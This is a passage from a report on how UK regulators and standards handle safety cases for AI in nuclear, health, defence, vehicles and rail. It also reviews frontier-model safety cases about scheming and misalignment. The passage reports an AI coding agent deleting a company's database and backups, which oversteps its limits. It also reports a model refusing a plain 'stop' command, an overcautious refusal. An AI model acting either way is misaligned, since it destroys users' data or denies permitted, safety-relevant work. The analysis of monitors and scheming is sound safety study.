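| Failure has little or no effect | Region 1 | Region 2 |

Regions 3 and 4 differ in how much time there is to check the AI's output. An engineer can check an AI-generated design for weeks before anyone builds it, so the regulators want a robust process for verifying it. A person may be able to check a control command too, but not before it has to be carried out. In region 4, either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to deal with its failure.

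A system in region 1 can still reduce safety indirectly. In the regulators' example, an AI system analyses maintenance records for a reactor's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often. Each trip shuts down the reactor, so the protection system has to act more often than it should. Suppose the protection system's pfd stays at 0.0001. If shutdowns rise from one to four a year, its expected failures rise from one in 10,000 years to one in 2,500.

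The regulators suggest a gap analysis for a new use that no standard covers, such as an AI adviser in a control room. The operator would list the standards for control rooms, software and the classification of systems, identify where the AI does not fit them, and find another way to manage the remaining risk. The regulators also advise using the simplest technology that will do the job, which may mean not using AI.

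The joint paper gives no failure rates for any region. The regulators write that there is currently no method for quantifying the probability that an AI component within a system will fail, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance of most AI systems. This position is stricter than necessary for a fixed model with one narrow, testable task, but it is easier to defend for systems that adapt in service or face inputs that nobody can sample properly.

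### How the 2026 route map grades risk

Adelard proposed a more detailed grading in the route map it delivered to ONR in March 2026. ONR paid for the route map but has not adopted it as a rule. One scale covers autonomy. Systems that only inform or advise are low risk, those with limited control are medium and fully autonomous ones are high. A separate table combines the consequence of a failure with the chance of noticing it:

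| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional monitors or people easily detect failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures are hard or impossible to detect | Low | Medium | High |

Including detectability improves on the four regions, because many wrong outputs from learned components look plausible. The two scales can give the same system different ratings, however. Sellafield's proposed sludge system is low risk on the autonomy scale, since it only advises an operator. But a wrong estimate of the sludge's strength may look correct, and if such an error affected the control of hydrogen, the system's rating in the table would be medium or high.

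Adelard does not give a rule for combining the two ratings, but it warns that an advisory system can be high risk if it misleads operators about critical decisions. A cautious assessor would therefore probably use the higher rating. Adelard also leaves out failure frequency because it is hard to determine and may change when developers retrain the model. The grades therefore cannot replace a reliability target, and they indicate how much trust a system needs but not what evidence would justify it.

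Adelard proposes that industry introduce learned components in four stages:

1. Systems with minimal safety risk, such as those that predict when a part needs maintenance. The duty holder must show that they do not interfere with safety functions.
2. Safety-related systems that conventional equipment can keep within safe limits, such as a learned shut-off function with a conventional backup.
3. Systems that are hard to monitor but whose failures are tolerable, perhaps because the plant has a safe state to return to.
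4. Safety-critical systems with tight restrictions, if the duty holder can show that the overall reduction in risk justifies them.

Research on all four would run in parallel, over three overlapping periods. Adelard allows one to two years to identify the gaps, one to five years to deal with the first systems, and three to ten years for more critical uses such as control rooms. It judged in March 2026 that the industry was still early in the first period. It expects regulators to accept the first low-integrity systems during the second period, and ONR to update its principles to cover AI in the same period.

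ONR's 2026 revision has come too early to draw on that research. Adelard had suggested adding principles on data and considering whether to replace the two legs with finer-grained arguments built from claims and evidence. ONR's draft principle on programmable systems reflects neither suggestion. ONR says it is open to another revision after 2026 for subjects that need more time, and learned components are an obvious candidate.

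### Health: two safety cases for one product

In England, two standards divide responsibility for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, general practices and care providers that use the software. Both require a clinical risk management process, documents that record it, and a clinical safety officer. This officer must be a registered health or care professional and signs off the system as safe to use.

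The division suits learned components fairly well, because their reliability depends on where people use them. Suppose a manufacturer tests a model for prioritising chest X-rays at three large hospitals. Its safety case might transfer to the buyer the risk that the model may do badly on images from older scanners. A small hospital with such a scanner would have to test the model on its own images or decide not to use it. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains that NHS organisations are entitled to see the manufacturer's safety case report, which lists the controls in the product and the risks transferred to the organisation.

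Manufacturers and hospitals do not routinely need an outside body to accept their safety cases, whereas a nuclear site needs ONR to accept its case. NHS England does check some suppliers. Its requirements for them, set out in *Clinical Safety*, include a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log that tracks each hazard from discovery to monitoring. Otherwise, much depends on a clinical safety officer employed by the manufacturer or hospital.

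NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. However, the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is legally required. Since 2018, Parliament has created a power to make such standards binding, and an extension of that power to IT providers took effect in February 2026. NHS England is likely to use both powers when it revises the standards.

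NHS England accepts that the current standards do not adequately address AI. All 11 focus groups it held between January and July 2025 identified AI governance as missing. They also wanted the standards to remain mandatory, with stricter requirements for riskier products and better checks on compliance. In its 2026 consultation, NHS England asked whether to vary the requirements by risk and whether to apply the standards to medical devices. Its only specific question about AI was whether the implementation guidance should cover it. Guidance would be quicker to update than a standard, but easier for suppliers to ignore.

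### Medical devices that change after approval

Software that diagnoses disease or recommends treatment is usually a medical device, so the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates it. The manufacturer must show that the device performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. For all but the lowest-risk class, an approved body (a company the MHRA has designated to assess devices) checks the evidence.

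This system is poorly suited to a device that its manufacturer retrains every few months, because a significant change can require a new assessment. In 2023 the MHRA and its US and Canadian counterparts published principles for predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what effect it expects. If the regulator accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new approval. Under the principles, plans should be limited in scope, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and maintained throughout the product's life.

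Suppose a plan allows a company to retrain a model with images from new hospitals, provided the new version finds at least 95% of tumours in a fresh test set. If the set contains 100 tumours, a version with a true detection rate of only 92% has about an 18% chance of finding 95 or more. If the company tested five such versions, each on its own set of 100, the chance that at least one would pass is about 63%. A sound plan therefore has to specify a pass mark, the size of the test and a limit on repeated attempts.

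The MHRA has also run a sandbox for medical AI, the AI Airlock, since 2024. Companies and regulators use it to work on problems such as explaining a model's outputs, validating the model with synthetic data and detecting when its performance declines after deployment. Like the nuclear sandbox, it helps establish what evidence a regulator would need but does not approve products.

### Defence

Defence Standard 00-056 sets the Ministry of Defence's safety management requirements for its contractors, including a safety case. Its companion, 00-055, covers "programmable elements", a term broad enough to include software, configurable chips and learned components. The contractor supplies evidence, and a named duty holder in the armed forces or the ministry decides whether to accept the risk of operating the equipment.

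The history of Defence Standard 00-055 shows the danger of prescribing a method. In the 1990s, the standard called for formal mathematical specification and proof in safety-critical software. Few contractors could do this on a large system, and the Ministry of Defence later moved to goal-based requirements. A similar rule today would exclude nearly all neural networks, because they have no complete specification to prove anything against.

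In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, an internal directive on dependable AI. It covers AI systems from planning to disposal and makes senior officers responsible for the use of AI in their parts of defence. It deals with ethical and legal risk as well as safety, so a project has to satisfy it in addition to the two defence standards. The directive binds the ministry's own staff and affects contractors mainly through their contracts.

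### Automated vehicles and the careful driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the UK's clearest safety benchmark based on human performance. A company that wants to put a self-driving vehicle on the road applies to the Secretary of State, who must be satisfied that the vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, which the Secretary of State judges with the help of a published statement of safety principles. Ministers must write those principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and so that road safety in Great Britain improves as a result.

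This benchmark is stricter than matching the average driver's record, because accident statistics include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If careful, competent drivers cause half as many deaths per mile as drivers in general, the distance a developer must cover without a death doubles from 460 million miles in the earlier example to about 920 million. Nobody can collect that much evidence before the first vehicle enters service, so the developer must also use evidence from the design, simulation, and less serious events such as near misses.

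The benchmark can also be interpreted in different ways. A vehicle might cause fewer deaths overall than careful drivers but hit cyclists more often, or make mistakes that no careful person would make. Comparing a single accident rate would not settle whether that is acceptable, so the wording of the safety principles matters a great deal.

The Act allows passenger services to begin under a separate permit scheme, before a vehicle has full authorisation. A service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local licensing authority. In June 2025 the government brought forward the planned start of small commercial pilots to spring 2026. The full Act is due to take effect in the second half of 2027. Pilots with a few dozen vehicles can reveal problems with pick-ups, roadworks and emergency services, but they are far too small to show that a vehicle meets the benchmark on deaths.

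### Aviation and rail

Aviation relies heavily on arguments from design. The Civil Aviation Authority certifies aircraft, and developers of airborne software normally follow DO-178C, which requires them to trace each requirement into the code and test that the code meets it. The standard requires more work where a failure would be more severe. Developers can't trace requirements into a learned component in the same way, so it is easiest to introduce one where a failure has little effect or a conventional system can override it.

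Railway operators need a safety certificate or authorisation, usually from the Office of Rail and Road. For a significant change, they can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent body checks the assessment. A learned system for spotting obstacles on the track may have no code of practice and no similar system to compare it with, so the operator would have to estimate the risk explicitly, which requires a failure rate that is hard to establish.

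### What the new technical standards add

IEC 61508, the source of safety integrity levels (SILs), predates modern machine learning. Its 2010 edition lists AI as a software technique for correcting faults and advises against using it at SIL 2 and above. Three newer documents are intended to cover machine learning.

The most general is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that places AI technology in three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II technology does not fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify additional methods that would provide the necessary properties. For Class III, no sufficient set of methods is known. The report also grades uses of AI by level, and the examples here apply those levels to the steam valve.

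| Level | Use of the AI | Steam valve example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety system | A model closes the valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A model looks for signs that a thermometer is failing |
| B1 | Helps to develop the safety system and can make decisions about how it works | A tool writes the valve program |
| B2 | Helps with development but cannot make such decisions | A tool suggests extra tests to an engineer |
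| C | Outside the safety system but could affect it indirectly | A model controls the steam flow and may overheat the vessel |
| D | Separated so that it cannot affect safety | A model forecasts the site's energy bills |

A small decision tree that an engineer can read might be Class I, even at level A1, while a deep network in the same role would be Class II at best. The classes reflect how far anyone can examine the technology, which the route map's tables omit. Adelard recognises that this matters but opposes discrete levels for it, because research moves quickly and new methods may solve problems that current ones cannot. The objection has some merit, but a duty holder choosing between a decision tree and a network needs a way to compare them now, and the classes at least make it consider which methods are available.

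ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. According to Adelard, it covers harm from development errors, random hardware faults and "output insufficiencies", where a component works as built but its outputs are not good enough. The last category is valuable because a model that misses a pedestrian may have no fault that an engineer could find and repair. Manufacturers can use the properties described in the standard to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. A UK duty holder would have to show separately that its risks were ALARP.

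The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET)'s 2024 guidance on AI in functional safety recommends that developers use an assurance case to justify any AI in a safety function. This fits UK practice well, though it leaves whoever writes the case to decide what evidence is sufficient. The standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, including its data, risks and responsibilities. Certification to this standard may show that a supplier is well run, but it is not evidence that a particular model is safe.

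Standards committees have been working on a new edition of IEC 61508 and on ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to turn the ideas in TR 5469 into requirements. Adelard's March 2026 overview of key recent standards includes neither. Adelard concluded at the time that AI standards were not mature enough to be a solid foundation for assessing AI systems. A duty holder can use TR 5469 to organise its argument, but complying with a technical report does not establish a SIL.

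### Where a comparison with people is enough

Regulators are most willing to accept a statistical comparison with people when people already do the job, their errors are measurable and a single error has limited consequences. Reading medical scans meets all three conditions. A manufacturer can test its model and several specialists on the same 1,000 scans and compare their error rates. Weld inspection is similar, and the industry already has a statistical target for it.

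Driving meets the first two conditions, but deaths per mile are so rare that a comparison takes years. Reactor protection meets none of the conditions, because people do not perform the function at the necessary speed, real demands are rare, and one failure could be catastrophic. ONR therefore wants evidence from the design as well as from tests, and aviation regulators treat flight-critical software similarly.

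Whether statistics are enough depends more on the system's function than on the sector. A nuclear site could justify a weld-reading model mainly with statistics and still need a design argument for the system that shuts down its reactor. Even where statistics are enough, the comparison has to cover the errors that matter most, such as missing the most aggressive tumours.

### Reporting duties after approval

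Regulators partly make up for weak evidence before approval by requiring reports afterwards. Nuclear licensees must have arrangements to notify, record, investigate and report incidents. Since June 2025, makers of medical devices in Great Britain have had to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health and two days for a serious public health threat. Aviation organisations must report significant occurrences within 72 hours. The Automated Vehicles Act makes it an offence for a company to withhold safety information or provide false safety information, and requires the government to monitor how automated vehicles perform and report on this every year.

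These duties work better for a crash, which everyone notices, than for a wrong answer that looks right. Suppose a model reads 100,000 scans a year, 1,000 of which show a disease, and drift raises its miss rate from 5% to 10%, so that it misses 100 patients a year instead of 50. If doctors trace only one miss in ten back to the software, the manufacturer's reports rise from about five a year to about ten, which it could mistake for chance. Routine checks on a random sample of scans would give a more reliable warning. The NHS focus groups also wanted the clinical safety standards to strengthen monitoring after a system enters use.

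### Goals without an agreed threshold

The main argument for goal-setting regulation is that it lets a duty holder propose technology the regulator did not foresee. After its 2026 sandbox, ONR concluded that the UK framework was suitable for AI and for innovation in general. The early history of Defence Standard 00-055 and IEC 61508's advice against AI also support goal-setting, because rules about method can shut out a new technology for years, even in uses where its failure would do little harm.

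The objection to a goal such as ALARP is that it does not specify when the evidence is sufficient. For conventional technology, companies can largely judge this from established good practice. In 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency acknowledged that there was "limited established relevant good practice" to use as a benchmark for AI, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. A company may therefore spend millions of pounds on a safety case without knowing whether 500 tests or 50,000 will satisfy the inspector. Inspectors might also reach different conclusions about similar systems.

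The lack of a threshold can weaken the regulator too. ONR has a duty to help the companies it regulates to grow, and in March 2026 the government accepted a recommendation for a programme to increase the nuclear industry's use of digital technology, including AI. An inspector who thinks the evidence is insufficient could more easily resist pressure to accept it if there were a published minimum to cite.

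A single numerical limit for all learned components would not work, because a limit strict enough for the most dangerous uses would be stricter than anyone could demonstrate and would amount to a ban. The "careful and competent" driver is a legal benchmark, but ministers and regulators still have to decide how a company can show that its vehicle meets it.

ONR's existing middle course for conventional software is to state the methods and reliability limits it initially expects for each class of system. It could publish a similar table for fixed models with one task. For the least critical class, it might accept a probability of failure on demand of 0.1 if the duty holder arranged independent tests on representative inputs, monitored for changes in those inputs and ran a new trial after retraining. The figures would be cautious and rest partly on judgement, as they did for conventional software.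 Adelard's grades could determine which systems qualify, but someone still has to specify the evidence for each grade, and the first approved systems would be the best place to start.

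## Language models as components, as authors and as subjects of safety cases

Most of the learned components described so far do one task, such as finding a pedestrian or grading a weld. A large language model, trained to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, can answer questions, write programs and follow instructions on almost any subject. Engineers can build such a model into equipment or use it to write code and safety documents. Companies that develop these models have also begun to write safety cases about them.

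### Language models inside equipment

Adelard's 2026 report for ONR accurately describes language models as tailored to natural language and able to generate text or images in response to prompts, but it leaves out much of what current models do. By December 2026 the strongest models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, running programs and changing files to do so. Stroud's slides for Adelard, *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (2026), cover scaffolding, the surrounding software that gives a model memory, tools and a way to plan. A hazard analysis therefore has to cover everything the model and its scaffolding can do, as well as what the model writes.

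Stroud gives an example from April 2026, when the founder of PocketOS reported that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's main database and the backups with a single command. When asked to explain, the agent accurately listed the safety rules it had broken. Asking the same agent to confirm an irreversible action is therefore a poor safeguard. It would be safer to withhold permission to delete backups, just as a mechanical stop prevents the steam valve from opening too far.

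False answers are another problem because they are usually fluent. Stroud shows a ChatGPT-written history of safety cases that places their emergence in the 1990s, but according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the UK nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. The 1990s date looks right to anyone who has heard of Piper Alpha. Other errors are obvious to a specialist. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, a NASA review by Graydon and Lehman (2025), reproduces an AI search summary about safety cases for "PES", which in this field means programmable electronic systems. The summary expanded it as personal protective equipment and discussed masks and gloves.

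York's AMLAS process was designed mainly for supervised learning, in which developers control the data and the training. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out that a company that buys a language model usually controls neither. The table shows how this affects each stage.

| AMLAS stage | What the buyer of a language model can do |
|---|---|
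| 1. Safety requirements | Derive them from the system's hazards, as before |
| 2. Measurable requirements | Write them only if the system restricts what people can ask and what the model can do |
| 3. Data | Check its own data, but not the text that the supplier used |
| 4. Training | Record why it chose the model, its settings and its instructions |
| 5. Verification | Test the model, without being sure that the test questions were absent from the training data |
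| 6. Deployment | Test the installed system, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model |

The last row can mean a lot of extra work. Lee and colleagues warn that suppliers may update a model outside the system owner's control, so the owner cannot keep using the version it assessed. If a site needs 459 failure-free tests to support a pfd of 0.01 with 99% confidence, and a specialist takes ten minutes to judge each answer, every update requires about two working weeks of judging. The site could avoid unplanned updates by downloading a model and running it on its own computers, but it still wouldn't know what the training data contained.

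Feakins and colleagues, of York and Jaguar Land Rover, propose an argument based on what the buyer can control: choosing a model, evaluating it in the vehicle, and adding guardrails and monitoring. They mark parts of it as incomplete, partly because it is unclear how a safety monitor would work. One common guardrail is a written instruction telling the model how to behave. They consider this untested in safety-critical uses, though it has had some success elsewhere.

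### A trial of spoken driving commands

The same researchers tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system that converts a driver's speech into text and uses a language model to choose a command for the vehicle. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models, ten for each of motorway driving, junctions and parking. The delays below include speech recognition, except for Gemini's average, which covers the model alone. The distances assume a speed of 30 metres per second.

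| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance covered in longest delay | Agreement with simple keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 140 m | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 140 m | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 160 m | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s | 105 s | 3,150 m | 19 of 30 |

Newer or smaller models may respond faster on average, but a safety case needs a limit on the maximum delay.

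The last column measures agreement with the keyword rules, not correctness. When the driver said "Please speed up", the keyword rules selected a move to the left lane. All four models did the same, so the researchers counted four agreements, although the driver had not asked to change lanes.

Individual failures are more informative. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the command "Stop here please". In another case, the driver asked to slow down and move right, but the speech recogniser produced no text and Claude chose to move left. A conventional program could have prevented this by rejecting the empty text. Feakins and colleagues present these results as proof that such failures can happen, not as an estimate of how often they happen. Even 30 correct responses out of 30 would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure probability is below about 0.1.

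A vehicle that follows instructions also needs to refuse dangerous ones. Yu and colleagues give the example of a passenger who tells the vehicle to reverse when someone is behind it. They extended a standard car-industry hazard analysis to cover safe instructions as well as dangerous ones, and used it to build a safety case for SimLingo, a driving system that runs in a simulator. One argument template covers rejecting dangerous instructions and another covers accepting safe ones. Both are needed because a model that rejected every instruction, including safe instructions to stop, would satisfy the first template. Developers have to set separate limits for accepting dangerous instructions and rejecting safe ones, as they do for missed pedestrians and false alarms.

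### Machine-written safety arguments

Adelard is particularly concerned that language models will write and test software, and expects more off-the-shelf products to contain model-written code. A duty holder may therefore acquire such code without choosing to. It would need to ask the supplier which parts a model wrote and who checked them, because a development record that describes only the human programmers' work would be weak evidence of production excellence.

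Models can also draft the safety case. Graydon and Lehman found 14 works that proposed using language models to write assurance arguments, suggest defeaters or translate parts of the arguments into formal logic. Only eight described a study of whether the idea worked.

Some studies tested a model's knowledge of safety case notation, for example by asking how many elements a goal structure has. The answers are in manuals available online, so a good score is little evidence that the model can judge an argument. Six studies tested whether a model could reproduce what people had already written. In one, researchers asked a model for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and human assessors compared its answers with an existing list. The model fully identified more than half of the defeaters.

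That result is hard to interpret. The examples in these studies came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so the models may have been repeating what they had seen in training. The examples were also small academic ones that lacked most of the material in a real aircraft safety case. Graydon and Lehman concluded in May 2025 that no study had shown the approach to be effective on full safety arguments. Models have improved greatly since then, but the earlier experiments still have these flaws. The review also covers arguments, not hazard analyses, so it gives no error rate for a machine-written hazard log.

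A model that finds only half of the defeaters could still help, depending on how people use it. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 70% of them and a model finds 50%. If they search independently, together they find 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%. But if the engineer reads the model's list first, searches less carefully and finds only 30% of what the model missed, the total is 65%, which is less than the engineer finds alone. Graydon and Lehman therefore want experiments on the people who supervise the models as well as on the models. They also suggest comparing the models with cheaper aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters.

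The effort of writing a safety case may itself be useful. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025), Robin Bloomfield asks whether people produce good cases despite struggling or because of it. If engineers come to understand a system through that struggle, a tool that removes it could improve the document but leave the duty holder with a poorer grasp of the risks. Stroud similarly argues that nobody can justify confidence in a system without understanding it.

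Bloomfield expects that engineers will have to justify using AI for now, but will later have to justify not using it. The later requirement would follow from ALARP if good experiments showed that a cheap tool reliably found hazards that people miss, because a duty holder could hardly argue that the cost of using it was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

### Proof of machine-written code

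Mathematical proof can let engineers trust code without trusting its author. An engineer writes a precise specification, and a language model writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it. A separate, much simpler program called a proof checker then verifies every step of the proof. If the checker is sound, any proof it accepts is valid, whether a person or a model wrote it.

For the original steam valve program, the specification might require the program to send the close command whenever either thermometer reads above 150 °C. A proof would cover every possible pair of readings, not just the sample covered by 5,200 tests. Such proofs once took too much work for most projects, which is partly why contractors struggled with the Ministry of Defence's requirement for them in the 1990s. Current language models can write long computer-checked proofs, so they could make this evidence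 practical for a much larger share of conventional software.

The proof would not show that the specification was right. If one chemical becomes dangerous at 140 °C, a program proved to meet the specification would still close the valve too late. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the specification contains a mistake that makes the program fail on one demand in 100. This adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the expected probability of failure, which equals ONR's limit for a whole computer-based safety system. Proof therefore strengthens the case for the code, but does not by itself justify abandoning that limit. Engineers would also need evidence about the thermometers, the timing and the computer that runs the program.

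The model also should not be the only author of the formal specification. If it mistranslates "either thermometer" as "both thermometers", it can produce a valid proof of the wrong property. A person who understands the plant needs to check the translation, which is usually much shorter than the program or its proof.

Proof is of little direct help with a learned component, but it could be useful for the conventional monitor beside it, because engineers can usually specify the monitor's limits precisely.

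### When one model checks another

A developer might ask one model to write a program and another to review it. Suppose the first leaves a serious fault in one module in 100, and the second overlooks 10% of such faults in general. If their errors are independent, one module in 1,000 still contains a serious fault after the review. If both tend to misread the same ambiguous requirements, the second might overlook 60% of the first model's faults, leaving six faulty modules in 1,000.

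Models from different companies may share much of their training text, so a different developer is weak evidence of independence. In the Talk2Drive trial, models from three companies all changed lanes when the driver asked to speed up. They may have agreed because they had received the same instructions about the driving scene, but a reviewing model would also often receive the same instructions as the model whose work it reviews.

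As with human supervisors, the duty holder can test the reviewing model with planted faults, including some that the writing model has made before. It can also add more diverse checks, such as a proof checker, a test on the real valve and an engineer who has read only the original requirement, because each is likely to miss different things. Without such evidence, UK nuclear practice gives little reason to accept one model's approval of another's work as an independent confidence building measure.

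### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Since 2024, AI developers have borrowed the safety case for use with frontier models, their most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended it for use in self-regulation and by government, but warned that open-ended uses make it hard to predict whether and how a model will cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, made safety cases a research topic that year and has since published templates. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

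Some of the method transfers easily to language models. A developer can state a precise claim, connect it to evidence, record defeaters and invite outsiders to challenge the result. But a conventional safety case covers a stated use in a stated environment, and a general-purpose model has neither. It also has no agreed list of hazards, and it has no operational profile because nobody knows how often users will make each kind of request. Heavy use makes even rare failures a concern. If a model answers a billion requests a day and one in 100 million leads to serious harm, that is ten serious harms a day. Ruling out such a rate would take about 460 million representative tests without a failure.

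Developers therefore often argue that a model is incapable of causing a particular harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper by safety assurance researchers at York, objects that such cases rely too heavily on tests of the finished model. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and testing is only part of the evidence. The paper also criticises a template in which a claim about cyberattack risk rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect them. Critics within AI research have said that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. The York researchers reply that building a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk from the start of development.

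### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model concerns "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both exceptional stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one. If assessors were 90% sure that each ability was missing, and the two judgements were independent, they could be 99% sure that at least one was missing. But both judgements rest on tests of the same model's behaviour, so anything that made those tests misleading could undermine both.

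*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that applied Assurance 2.0 and in which Bloomfield took part. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses, but found that it lacked basic information. The case covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not define severe harm or describe the tools and safeguards around the model.

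The reviewers also challenged a central premise, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind had inferred from it that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The reviewers cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Their definition of severe harm starts at losses of $1 billion, so the CrowdStrike failure qualifies but the Knight Capital error does not. Both were accidents, so the company could narrow its premise to deliberate sabotage. It would then have to explain why controls that let through a harmful mistake would stop a harmful change made on purpose.

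Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. The same gap exists between a component's results on a test set and its behaviour in a plant. They also wanted the case to state what would make it invalid, because it relies on Gemini lacking certain abilities, and developers are working to improve some of them.

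The review shows that outsiders can find important gaps in about four person-months, even with little help from the developer. It does not show how much Assurance 2.0 contributed, because no second team reviewed the case using another method. The two reviewers who tried Assurance 2.0's confirmation measures found the exercise useful but the outputs "not directly useful". The reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although it was unclear whether the company had used the case to make such a decision or had written it only as research.

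### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of unintended aims, is organised around eight claims and lists its own limitations. One claim is that the analysis of threats is sufficient, much like the side claim that a hazard log is complete. Another is that serious, unknown misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four claims support this one, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Several weaker pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion only if they are at least partly independent, and all four claims draw on Anthropic's experience with its own models and training.

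In the same section, Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviews the assessment. The review might identify gaps, but it is not independent because Claude belongs to the family of models being assessed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the report for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. A conclusion can therefore be right even if the argument for it is weak, but it may not hold for the next model, which may be more capable.

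For an earlier assessment, Anthropic had given METR other materials as well as the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, found that the evidence was generally clear but that more analysis would help in some places.

Anthropic gave METR extensive unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say whether any redaction mattered to its findings. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. None of these reviewers had ONR's power to refuse permission.

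Even a strong safety case from the developer would be of limited use to a company that wants to put the model in a plant or a vehicle. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote about catastrophic harm, whereas the operator of the steam vessel needs to know how often the model will give bad advice about a valve. To find this out, the operator has to define the use, identify the hazards and test the model on questions from its own plant.
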